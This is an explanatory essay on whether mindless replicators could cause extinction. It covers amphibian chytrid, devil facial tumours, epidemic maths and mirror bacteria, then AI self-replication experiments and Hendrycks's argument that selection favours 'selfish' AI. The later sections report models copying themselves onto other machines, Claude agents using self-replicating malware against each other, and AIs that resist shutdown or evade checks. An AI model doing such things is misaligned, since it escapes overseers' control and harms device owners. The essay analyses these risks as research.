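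Those counts are disputed. Max Lambert and colleagues replied in the same journal in 2020 that the data and methods behind the 501 were deficient, and that nobody yet knew which species the fungus had harmed or how many. Scheele's group stood by the number. *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species* (2011) had already checked 421 species that the Red List described as threatened by the disease, and found confirmed infection and illness in only 15% of them. *Silent Springs* (2009) had warned against overstating the fungus's role, since habitat loss, pollution and introduced species do much of the harm and can make the disease worse. But *Evolution of research on global amphibian declines* (2025) notes that many species vanished from apparently undisturbed places, which habitat loss doesn't explain. Frogs that disappeared before anyone had described the fungus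 are also hard to test for it. The true number of extinctions caused by the fungus may be well below 90, but is very unlikely to be zero.

The Tasmanian devil, a marsupial carnivore, has a contagious cancer. The tumour cells spread when devils bite each other, and all the cells descend from those of a single female who died decades ago. *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours* gives an estimate of 130,000 to 150,000 devils in the early 1990s. Observers first photographed the tumours in 1996. McCallum and Jones (2006) reported in *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* that by 2005 the disease was present across more than half of the species' range and devil numbers had fallen substantially. *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* (2013) described the probable outcome as further collapse, if not complete extinction, unless people could protect tumour-free populations.

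That forecast now looks too pessimistic. *The devil in more detail* (Storfer, Beer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the disease is still nearly 100% lethal and has spread through most of the devils' range, but the devils persist. *The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils* (2023) reports that several models fitted to long-term monitoring data also suggest this cancer probably won't drive them extinct. Nobody knows, though, how well the species can last at such low numbers. A second contagious cancer, which began independently in a male, is now spreading too.

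### Why epidemics usually stop short

The standard model of an epidemic explains why a pathogen tends to run out of victims before the victims run out. Let $s$ be the share of a population that has never caught the disease, $i$ the share now infected, and $r$ the share that has recovered or died. If everyone mixes evenly, then

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=-\beta s i,\qquad \frac{dr}{dt}=\gamma i,$$

where $\beta$ measures how readily the disease passes between people and $1/\gamma$ is how long someone stays infectious. The ratio $R_0=\beta/\gamma$ is the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune.

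Each case infects $R_0 s$ others on average, so the epidemic starts to shrink once $s$ drops below $1/R_0$. With $R_0=3$ this happens when a third of the population is still uninfected. Many more people catch the disease on the way down, but not all of them. Dividing the first equation by the second gives $ds/dr=-R_0 s$, and therefore $s=e^{-R_0 r}$. At the end nobody is infected, so $r=1-s$ and the share that escapes, $s_\infty$, satisfies

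$$s_\infty=e^{-R_0(1-s_\infty)}.$$

For $R_0=3$ the solution is about 0.06, so about 6% of people never catch the disease. In a population of eight billion, that is around 480 million people. The equation is the same whether the others recover or die. Even a disease that killed everyone it infected would leave those 480 million alive, because deaths would thin out the population until the remaining infected people seldom met anyone new.

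The protection weakens quickly as the reproduction number rises. With $R_0=10$, about 360,000 people would escape infection, and with $R_0=18$, often given as the upper end for measles, only about 120 would. Real populations don't mix evenly, and people stay at home when their neighbours are dying, so more people would survive than the model predicts. But any reassurance from the model depends on its particular numbers and assumptions, not on a law that parasites must spare their hosts.

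In the simplest models, a parasite that lives on one host species always dies out before the host does. Francisco de Castro and Benjamin Bolker reviewed the exceptions in *Ecology Letters* in 2005, comparing the theoretical ways a parasite could wipe out its host with real cases. In field studies, the most common explanations were a host population that was already small and the presence of other host species. A small population can die out by chance even if the average outcome is survival. Other hosts keep the parasite going while the vulnerable species dwindles. The chytrid fungus, for example, infects hundreds of species, so it can survive the loss of one of them.

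Another exception is when contacts don't become rarer as the population thins. Animals that seek each other out to mate may meet about as often when there are a thousand of them as when there are ten thousand. Each infected animal then contacts the same number of others however many have died, and the first equation becomes $dS/dt=-\beta SI/(S+I)$, where $S$ and $I$ are now numbers of animals rather than shares. If the disease always kills, the ratio $I/S$ grows at the constant rate $\beta-\gamma$. This rate is positive for any reproduction number above one, so the ratio grows without limit. The number of healthy animals falls towards zero, and the 6% no longer escape infection.

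This is roughly why the forecasts for the Tasmanian devil were so pessimistic, since devils keep biting each other even when few are left. The calculation leaves out births and differences in resistance, and the devils' survival suggests that such omissions matter. The risk from small numbers hardly applies to humans, because there are eight billion of us spread over every continent. The other exceptions could in principle apply, since many human diseases also live in animals and some spread through contacts that people seek out. No known disease combines these features with near-total lethality and rapid spread.

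### Selection does not protect the host

Selection favours whichever variant leaves more copies than its competitors now, even if its method later ruins the whole population. Pathogens therefore won't necessarily evolve to spare their hosts, even though a species that destroys its food supply starves. In the extreme case, which biologists call evolutionary suicide, selection itself drives a population to extinction.

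Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer produced something like this in the laboratory in 2003, with the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. When food runs out, its cells gather into a mound in which some become tough spores and most of the others die. Some mutants, known as "cheaters", do little of the building but form more than their share of the spores. Fiegna and Velicer mixed cheaters with normal cells and put the mixtures through several rounds of starvation and regrowth. In some mixtures the cheaters persisted at high numbers, and in others they died out. In the remaining mixtures they became so common that too few builders were left, and the whole population died.

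No cell in that dish could have noticed the problem, and noticing would not have helped, because cells that did not hold back would have replaced any that did. (The discussion of competition below covers whether firms or AI systems can fall into the same trap.) The result means we cannot explain our survival by supposing that pathogens restrain themselves. A shortage of hosts, resistance among the hosts and distance have stopped them, and a replicator that got around all three would not stop on its own.

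### Mirror bacteria

The candidate that scientists now discuss most is a hypothetical organism called a mirror bacterium. Many biological molecules are "chiral", meaning that they could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves. Known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have all of this reversed. In isolation it would work exactly as its ordinary counterpart does, but its molecules would not fit those of other living things.

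*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Science*, called for nobody to make a mirror organism. Its 38 signatories included people who had hoped to create mirror life themselves, and some had attended a 2019 workshop that recommended the idea to the US National Science Foundation. According to Stephen Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, the group later tried to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence, and failed. The immunologist Timothy Hand was sceptical at first because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after looking at how the body detects an invader before it makes any antibodies, because those earlier steps rely heavily on molecules of a particular handedness.

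The warning is that the same mismatch could protect a mirror bacterium in several ways. Immune systems in people, other animals and plants might fail to recognise it or fight it effectively. Viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest it. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They also thought countermeasures would probably fail, because nobody could apply them across whole ecosystems.

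If they are right, the epidemic model is not very reassuring. A mirror bacterium would not depend on any one host, and might persist in the environment and keep infecting people, however few remained. It would be dangerous without rationality, agency or intelligence, although, as with grey goo, somebody would have to build it.

One of the critics' objections is that mirror life is remote. Zhu (2025), a molecular biologist who works on mirror molecules, argued in *Nature* that a mirror organism is well beyond present-day science and that moratoria on basic research would be premature. Zhu's group needed nearly four years to make one fragment of a mirror protein, and a cell has hundreds or thousands of components. The scientists who issued the warning estimated 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) reports that participants in a British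 expert meeting thought a mirror organism was at least decades away, though they couldn't rule out a breakthrough. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota used non-living chemicals to assemble a synthetic cell that copied its own genome, grew and divided for a few generations. It isn't a mirror cell, or even alive in the usual sense. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that sufficiently powerful AI could considerably shorten the time needed to create mirror life.

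Mirror bacteria might not be dangerous even if they existed, and the best argument for this is that they would struggle to find food, since many of the nutrients around them would have the wrong handedness. *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life*, in Developments Today, reports that a modelling study from May 2026 concluded that this would make it hard for mirror organisms to survive in the wild. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington also said that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage". Adamala and colleagues reply that some common bacteria can live on simple molecules that have no handedness, and that freedom from predators might make up for a poor diet. Nobody has good measurements to show whether the poor diet or the lack of predators would have the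 larger effect.

The immune system may also do better than the warning suggests. The chemist David Perrin told AAI (2025), an association of immunologists, that the *Science* article exaggerated the danger and neglected the body's capacity to respond and the range of available drugs. Zhu points out that some sugars on the surface of cells already vary in handedness, so a mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger reaction than isolated mirror proteins do. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (2026) adds that some ordinary bacteria have capsules made of right-handed amino acids, and that mammals can produce antibodies against them. But it also says that an important part of the immune response, which needs help from T cells, would probably fail. Participants at the British meeting said that the mismatch that hides a mirror bacterium from its host might also make it worse at causing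 disease, but they did not know how the two effects would balance.

Direct experiments would require making mirror bacteria, which everyone wants to avoid. *Microbial Primer* (2026) suggests growing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients instead. Because the mismatch is symmetrical, this would show how mirror bacteria might grow on ordinary nutrients. Until someone does more of these experiments, the case for catastrophe is a plausible extrapolation from known biology, and the case against it is no better tested.

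Scientific bodies have mostly concluded that this is enough to justify not building mirror organisms. A statement from a 2025 conference at Asilomar, in California, said that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Several American funders have ruled out paying for such work, but *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reported in February that the major scientific bodies had not themselves imposed a moratorium. On 9 March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board published a brief, *Mirror Life*, describing the risks of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high" and those of mirror molecules as low. In July the United States barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms, and RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) argued that prevention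 is the only reliable defence.

The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, published after a meeting in Singapore in September, explained that there is still no binding global ban on creating mirror life and that many of the funding rules do not cover private money. There is also no scientific consensus on the size of the danger. Participants at a 2025 workshop held by the US National Academies expressed a variety of views, and a summary of the main points in the Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) includes the remark that significant evidence for assessing the threat is lacking.

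### What can be inferred from survival?

Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending it each year, its chance of surviving this long would have been $e^{-20}$, or about one in 500 million. At 1 in 100,000 a year, the chance would have been about 14%, and at one in a million, about 82%. Our survival is therefore strong evidence against the first figure, but only weak evidence for choosing between the other two. Bostrom's view that natural extinction is very unlikely within a century rests on this kind of reasoning, which applies to natural plagues as well as asteroids and volcanoes.

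Our record of survival could mislead us, because if a replicator had wiped out life on Earth, nobody would be here to observe it. If replicators killed everything on 999 of a thousand Earth-like planets before intelligent life appeared, the inhabitants of the remaining planet would still look back on an unbroken record of survival, just as we do. They would be wrong to conclude from it that replicators are usually harmless. A possible reply is that more observers would exist if planets were generally safe, so our being alive is some evidence of safety. Whether that inference is sound is a long-standing dispute about probability.

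Diseases of frogs and Tasmanian devils are useful evidence because we would still be here to observe those animals' extinction, whereas we could not observe our own. Mindless replicators do sometimes destroy a species, but the clearer cases involve small or confined populations, or a pathogen that can live on other hosts. This is mildly reassuring about the threat natural diseases pose to a species as numerous and widespread as ours.

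Our survival alongside living replicators is much weaker evidence about replicators that people design. Living replicators evolve at the same time as their potential victims. Evolution also works by small steps, each of which has to function, so it can miss designs that engineers can build, such as supersonic aircraft. Adamala and colleagues argue that no series of such steps could turn existing life into its mirror image. If they are right, our survival so far is not evidence that mirror bacteria would be harmless. The same applies to grey goo made of diamond-like material.

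This would change if mirror organisms were discovered in nature. Zhu raises the possibility that they have always existed there and still do, in which case the biosphere has been living with them safely. The prevailing view is that they don't exist, though nobody has shown this conclusively. Participants in the National Academies workshop also noted a survivorship bias that makes new organisms look more formidable than they may be. Biologists' data on how organisms fare in the wild come from those that succeeded, but a new organism might die even if it had strong advantages.

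## Could self-copying software become the equivalent of grey goo?

Grey goo would have to build its copies out of matter, whereas self-copying software only has to write itself onto computers that people have already built, powered and connected. Computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer without human help, have spread on public networks for decades, so unlike grey goo they have a track record.

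### Worms without intelligence

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the first famous worm on 2 November 1988. According to the consultancy Eraneos, it infected more than 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time. The worm could infect the same machine repeatedly, and the copies used so much capacity that large parts of the network stopped working. But it ran on only two families of computer, and the strain it put on them made it obvious. Programmers at several universities soon figured out how it worked and circulated fixes.

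SQL Slammer, also called Sapphire, spread far faster. The worm was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph, and infected computers running certain Microsoft database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected an estimated 75,000 machines in all.

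Slammer tried internet addresses at random. Suppose that $N$ machines are vulnerable and $I$ of them already carry the worm. If each infected machine tries $r$ addresses a second, out of $A$ addresses in total, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{r\,I\,(N-I)}{A}.$$

While $I$ is small, growth is exponential at the rate $rN/A$. With 75,000 vulnerable machines and about 4.3 billion addresses, a doubling time of 8.5 seconds implies that each infected machine tried about 4,700 addresses a second. As $I$ approaches $N$, more of these attempts reach machines that are already infected, and growth slows.

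Slammer's own traffic also slowed it down. At 4,700 tries a second each, 75,000 machines would have made about 350 million a second. The actual rate peaked at around 55 million after about three minutes, because parts of the network had no more capacity.

Moore, Paxson and colleagues judged in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the worm spread too quickly for any human response to be effective. Administrators cleaned up afterwards by blocking the worm's traffic, restarting machines and installing a patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier. If half the vulnerable machines had been patched beforehand, the worm would have infected half as many, and the number infected would have taken twice as long to double.

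Slammer contained no code designed to damage the computers it infected. But Nicholas Weaver, one of the analysts who studied the worm, said in a statement published by SpaceDaily that a slightly larger version could have erased their hard drives.

In the terms of the grey goo debate, each of these worms had a narrow diet, because it could enter only machines with particular flaws. Once people had fixed those flaws, it could no longer spread. A worm that could work out how to enter unfamiliar machines would have a much larger $N$.

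### The experiments of 2026

A worm containing a language model might become the equivalent of grey goo. The model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and anyone can download the weights of an "open-weight" model. To copy itself, the model has to gain control of another computer, transfer its weights and some supporting software to it, and start the copy running.

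In 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested seven leading models on the steps involved in copying themselves. The models did well at obtaining computing power, for instance by navigating the websites of firms that rent it out. They struggled to install copies on other machines and to keep their access, and none could do everything.

By May 2026, models could complete the whole sequence under easy conditions. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models access to computers with four kinds of planted security flaws. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B copied itself in 6% to 19% of attempts, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B did so in 33%. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, compared with about 5% for Opus 4 a year earlier. In *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, Min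 (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that autonomous self-replication "is no longer hypothetical".

Claude has no access to its own weights, so the 81% is how often it installed a copy of Qwen in this test. If that copy went on to infect other machines, it would do so at Qwen's success rate, not Claude's.

However, even a low success rate might be enough for a worm to spread. In the epidemic model, a worm's reproduction number is its success rate multiplied by the number of machines each copy tries before someone removes it. At a 33% success rate, the worm spreads if each copy tries more than three machines. At 6%, each copy needs to try about 17, which is not many where targets are plentiful and nobody is watching.

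A more serious limitation is that real targets are usually harder to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, pointed out that the researchers had planted the flaws for the models to find. An expert interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. Palisade's public simulator of a worldwide outbreak assumes that agents would succeed as often in the real world as in the laboratory. The researchers had also told the models to replicate, so the experiment didn't test whether they would do so without being told.

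In June, researchers in Toronto tested a worm on a more varied network of 33 machines, including Windows and Linux computers and smart devices. The worm ran an open-weight model on the computers it had taken over and used it to tailor its attack to each target. In 15 seven-day runs, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines, or about 62% of the network. The network had flaws that are common in real company networks, but it was isolated and lacked the active defenders a company might have. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who was not directly involved, told Scientific American that the work was a "wake-up call".

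In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an Anthropic study published on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) concluded that small models might be months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap household electronics, such as smart ovens and unbranded Android TV boxes. They expected such a worm to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days, but to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes them calling this possibility a "digital slime mold".

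Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes the evidence, which came from separate experiments. In one, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In another, 15 TV boxes costing about $55 each jointly ran a somewhat larger model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, at 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly one word every three or four seconds.

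The third experiment tested copying. Anthropic set up eight simulated Android devices with an unprotected entry point. An agent had to spread from one device to the next, transferring files and getting a language model running on each. GLM-5.2, a large Chinese open-weight model, succeeded on all eight devices in four of five trials and on seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test could finish without GLM-5.2's help.

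But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and takes up more than a terabyte. It was far too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each of them. Anthropic therefore showed that a large model can spread a small one and that a small model can set itself up on unfamiliar hardware, but did not show a small model spreading itself.

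Zhou and Freeman expected this gap to close soon. If small models kept improving at their historical rate, one with 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2's capability by the end of 2026. The projection uses an index of general ability, which only roughly predicts how well a model will do at a particular task. Chris Canal, who runs a company that evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have guessed the summer of 2027. Neither estimate includes the time a worm would need to get past real security.

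### From one copy to two million

Two million devices is a realistic scale, because Kimwolf, a conventional botnet (a network of hijacked devices under an attacker's control), has already reached it. One copy needs 21 doublings to become two million, since $2^{21}$ is about 2.1 million. At three days per doubling, that takes 63 days.

| Worm | Doubling time | Time for 21 doublings |
|---|---|---|
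| Slammer (2003) | 8.5 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Code Red (2001) | 37 minutes | 13 hours |
| Toronto worm, averaged over its week | 1.6 days | 34 days |
| Hypothetical household AI worm | 3 days | 63 days |

The last column assumes that growth never slows. Slammer and Code Red both ran out of vulnerable machines well before two million.

Three days is plausible but has not been measured. Anthropic estimated that, at the speed of the TV boxes, setting up a new host would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma4-26B-A4B. Failed attempts and the search for new targets would add to this. But if each copy of the model occupied 15 boxes, as Gemma did, two million boxes would hold only about 133,000 copies, and 17 doublings would be enough to fill them.

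As self-copying software spreads, the number of copies available to infect other devices grows. Tom's Hardware calculates that a single agent would need about 6,300 years to infect two million devices, even at 28 hours each. That arithmetic is roughly right, but it makes the task sound hopeless because it leaves out this growth. Divided among 133,000 copies, the same work would take less than three weeks.

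What slow growth does change is the position of the defenders. Suppose that each copy makes new ones at a rate $b$ and that people clean infected devices at a rate $c$. Then

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=b\,I\left(1-\frac{I}{N}\right)-c\,I.$$

If the number of infected devices doubles every three days without any cleaning, $b$ is about 0.23 a day. If the average device stays infected for ten days, $c$ is 0.1 a day. The doubling time then rises to about 5.3 days, the nine weeks become 16, and growth stops when the worm holds 57% of the vulnerable devices. If the average infection lasts less than 4.3 days, the worm dies out. To stop Slammer this way, people would have had to clean the average machine within about 12 seconds.

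So ordinary maintenance could defeat a slow worm, but owners of cheap TV boxes seldom do any. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* explains that many of them have no idea that a botnet is using their devices. If people removed 99% of the copies and then stopped, the worm would return to its former size in about 20 days. Internet providers could notice a problem more easily than owners, because sending models of several gigabytes between devices and running each model across many of them would create a lot of traffic.

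### Agents stored as text

Some AI agents would be much easier to copy than a model. OpenClaw, an open-source framework that became popular in early 2026, lets a language model carry out long tasks on a computer. Almost everything that distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another, such as its personality and instructions, is in a few text files of about 50 kilobytes. The framework is free to download, and the agent uses whichever language model it is connected to for reasoning.

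A terabyte of weights is 20 million times as large as those files. The weights would take more than nine days to upload over a home connection at 10 megabits a second, while the files would take 0.04 seconds. An agent with access to its owner's cloud account could rent a server, install the framework, copy its files across and start the second agent. Current models can easily do all of this.

Text files do nothing on their own. To run, the copy needs a server and a language model, and usually money to pay for both. The hosting company can therefore stop it by shutting down the server, the model's provider by refusing its requests, and payment firms by freezing its funds. The agent's closure, to use the term applied to self-copying factories, is well below 100%.

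These controls weaken if the agent can switch to an open-weight model on a machine that nobody supervises. People have also experimented with agents that earn their own money, from gig work to cryptocurrency, and although many have failed, some have succeeded. Other people may help such agents spread because they like the idea.

The likely harms are scams, spam and stolen computing power, much as with computer viruses. Agents that spread by copying a text file could become a problem sooner than models that copy their own weights, because the copying takes so little skill. Their spread would also be weaker evidence that they were dangerous, since an agent can copy a text file without being good at anything else. A model that could steal its own weights from a well-defended company would be a formidable hacker, whether or not it ever copied itself.

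### Is an AI worm an agent?

Slammer had no beliefs, goals or plans, so it is a clear case of a non-agentic replicator. But for an AI worm to set itself up on an unfamiliar device, its model has to identify the device, choose a step based on its expected result, check what happened and try something else if the step failed. This meets the working definition of an agent, at least for the duration of the task. Planning also makes AI worms potentially worse than Slammer, because it lets them infect more kinds of device.

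However, a lineage can survive without any copy aiming to preserve it. In Palisade's experiment, the researchers gave the instruction to replicate, and each model passed the prompt to its copy along with the weights. A copy could aim only to set up the next machine, and the lineage would continue because every copy passed on the same task. A worm could therefore last for years even if it were made of systems almost as short-sighted as the one Krueger and Shah imagined, whose goals only ever cover the next five seconds.

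A lineage of copies can improve without anyone retraining the model. Anthropic let copies of Qwen3.5-9B leave notes for their successors on how to get a model running. The success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, and Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that the higher figure came in the fifth generation. This differs from the blind variation by which viruses improve, because the notes come from agents that can describe what went wrong.

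Self-copying can also begin as a means to an unrelated end. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment, published in August 2026, with three copies of the same Claude model. Each had to translate a shared program into another programming language, and their objectives conflicted. The agents used self-replicating malware against one another. Anthropic designed the experiment to resemble behaviour it had already seen in real use.

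The malware in that case was mindless, but it existed because agents had found it useful. Grey goo would probably need an inventor too, and until recently every worm's inventor was human. The experiments with AI worms therefore give little support to the claim that danger requires no agency. They do suggest that a replicator could be dangerous without having long-term goals, and without being very reliable, since the Qwen models failed most of the time.

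### Cheaper attacks or a new kind of threat?

Several security specialists see these worms as a cheaper version of a familiar threat. O'Reilly noted that malware has been copying itself for decades and that only the language model is new. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, makes the fullest case for this view in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*. Bailey helped analyse Mirai, a botnet that in 2016 ran on routers and cameras with many different chips. People had to adapt Mirai to each new type of chip, but AI might take over that work. Bailey thinks this would "change the economics between attackers and defenders" but would not let attackers do anything new.

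Bailey also objects to the term "self-replicating". In Anthropic's scheme many devices share one model, so an infected device would not hold a complete copy of the worm. He expects most devices in a real AI botnet to run a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. If so, some parts of the network would matter more than others, and defenders who found the machines running the models could damage it more than the slime mould comparison suggests.

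A change in costs can still matter. In the Toronto experiment, the infected machines supplied the computing power, so each additional infection cost the attacker nothing. More importantly, a single patch could close Slammer's only way in, but a worm that looked for a different weakness on every machine would force defenders to fix many flaws at once. Defenders are slow to fix even one, as Slammer showed.

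Bailey answers that well-secured devices are hard for any attacker to enter, including an AI. Anthropic also proposes conventional defences. Internet providers could warn customers whose devices are infected and restrict their connections, as they did against Mirai, and other countries could follow Britain in banning easily guessed default passwords. Safeguards inside the models look less promising, because Canal's company found that almost any published technique for removing them from an open-weight model works.

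### From infection to catastrophe

Last September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within a year AI might be able to take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet (The Korea Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns*, 2026). Even such a takeover would not by itself be an existential catastrophe.

Self-copying software has so far done limited damage. Mirai knocked Amazon, PayPal, Reddit and other sites offline for many users in the United States and Europe, and Sony put its loss at about $2.7 million in net revenue. Future worms could cost far more. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters in 2025 for *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*. When they considered a world in which AI had made the most advanced hacking skills widely available, their median estimate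 of the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected annual damage rose to tens of billions of dollars.

That is still less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. The survey was a small pilot on economic losses in a particular year, so it can't rule out something much worse. But it suggests that the outcomes specialists usually study are far less severe than human extinction.

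To kill people in large numbers, a worm would have to disable things they depend on, such as electricity, water treatment, hospitals or food distribution. TV boxes and ovens control none of these. A worm could use these devices to flood other systems with traffic, as Mirai did, but a lasting failure of the power grid would require access to much better-protected machines, or physical damage that takes a long time to repair.

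The failure would then have to outlast every attempt to fix it. People can disconnect equipment, wipe it and restore it from backups, or operate some of it by hand. Civilisation existed without computer networks until a few decades ago. Losing them suddenly might now cause mass starvation if the breakdown lasted long enough, because eight billion people depend on supply chains that run on software. Even that would be an existential catastrophe only if nobody survived or the survivors could never rebuild.

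Software also depends on human industry in a way that grey goo would not. Goo could keep feeding on the biosphere after the last person had died, but a worm needs working computers, which need electricity, repairs and eventually replacements from some of the most complicated factories in the world. A worm that destroyed all this would stop running too. That wouldn't keep it from spreading until then, just as the cheating bacteria kept spreading until their population collapsed, but the survivors would no longer have a worm to fight.

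A mindless worm could get around this limit by setting off something more lethal, for example by causing a failure in military systems that starts a nuclear war. Most of the deaths would then come from weapons that people had built and connected.

The other route is a much more capable model, which might use stolen computers to pursue its own aims. As an alternative to the slime mould, Zhou and Freeman mention a powerful model that rapidly breaks into data centres. Their experiments did not demonstrate this, and such a system would be dangerous mainly because of what it could plan and do. It would gain little computing power from household gadgets. Anthropic estimates that two million hijacked TV boxes could run models about as fast as 40 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which would usually fit in five data-centre servers. The servers would be much easier to switch off than the TV boxes.

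## Can selection and competition do the harm with nobody planning it?

The cheating soil bacteria destroyed their own populations without any cell planning it. Firms, countries and AI systems also compete, and something that helps each one win might ruin them all in the same way.

In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out the three conditions that selection needs. Individuals must differ (variation), later individuals must resemble earlier ones (inheritance), and some variants must leave more copies than others because of how they differ (differences in success). A population that meets these conditions shifts towards whatever leaves the most copies. That makes selection an optimiser, although nothing in the process represents the future.

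Suppose that one variant leaves $1+s$ copies for every copy its rival leaves. If $p_t$ is its share of the population after $t$ generations, then

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=(1+s)^t\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

A variant with a 5% advantage that starts at one in a million reaches half the population after $\ln(10^6)/\ln(1.05)\approx 283$ generations. It stays below 1% for the first 189, so an observer could easily miss it for two-thirds of the time. 283 generations take about 7,000 years for humans and about four days for bacteria that divide every 20 minutes. With a 50% advantage, the variant would reach half the population in about 34 generations.

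Selection is also wasteful. In the standard model, where the number of copies each individual leaves varies by chance, the line of a single new individual with a 5% advantage has about a 90% chance of dying out. And selection can't favour a variant that does worse now, even if it would do better later.

### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Companies and armies use many different systems, new systems reuse the code, data and designs of old ones, and people adopt some systems more than others. No AI has to reproduce by itself, because imitation is enough for inheritance. Web browsers evolved this way. Chrome did so well that Microsoft built a new browser on the same underlying technology.

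Hendrycks then argues that the AI systems that spread will tend to be "selfish", meaning that their behaviour spreads their own information at people's expense, whether or not they intend it. For example, a business agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" would have more options than one with the rule "never break the law", so it would sometimes earn more, and other firms would copy it. Similarly, an AI that is hard to switch off is more likely to be running next year than one that is easy to switch off.

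Competition also gives people reasons to stop supervising AI. In Hendrycks's scenario, a firm checks its AI's work carefully at first, then drops the checks after months without a mistake. Later it gives the AI vague goals, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Firms that hold back lose business to firms that don't. Hendrycks compares two chess programs as evidence that the trend has begun. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, is much stronger and much harder to understand. The comparison shows developers giving up transparency for performance, though not an AI behaving selfishly.

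Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly. An AI that takes over somebody's job counts as selfish even if it has no idea what a human is, and by that standard the power loom was selfish too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, also counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to interpret. It is therefore fairly easy to show that selection favours selfish AI in this sense, but much harder to show that this would lead to a catastrophe.

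Hendrycks relies on agency to make that step. He says that Darwinian evolution becomes worrying when it acts on agents, which can behave flexibly and influence the world directly, and that evolving things such as car designs can't wipe people out. In his argument, nobody has to plan the catastrophe, but selection does have to produce capable agents.

### Wolves or dogs?

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs, because they kill aggressive animals or stop them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich think the key factor is who controls reproduction. People decide which AI systems to develop, release and discard, so AI is so far a domesticated species.

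The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites to show that selection doesn't depend on biology, helps to locate the disagreement. Let $z$ be some trait of an AI system, such as how readily it deceives its users, and let $w$ be the number of successors it leaves. The average level of the trait then changes in each generation by

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w},$$

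where $\Delta z$ is the difference between a system and its successors. The covariance is positive if deceptive systems leave more successors and negative if companies withdraw them. The other term covers changes made during copying. Random mutation often contributes little to it, but engineers can change a trait on purpose, so in AI it could be large. The equation therefore applies to AI, as Hendrycks says, but it doesn't predict whether deception will spread. That depends on what developers and customers reward and on how well they can detect deception.

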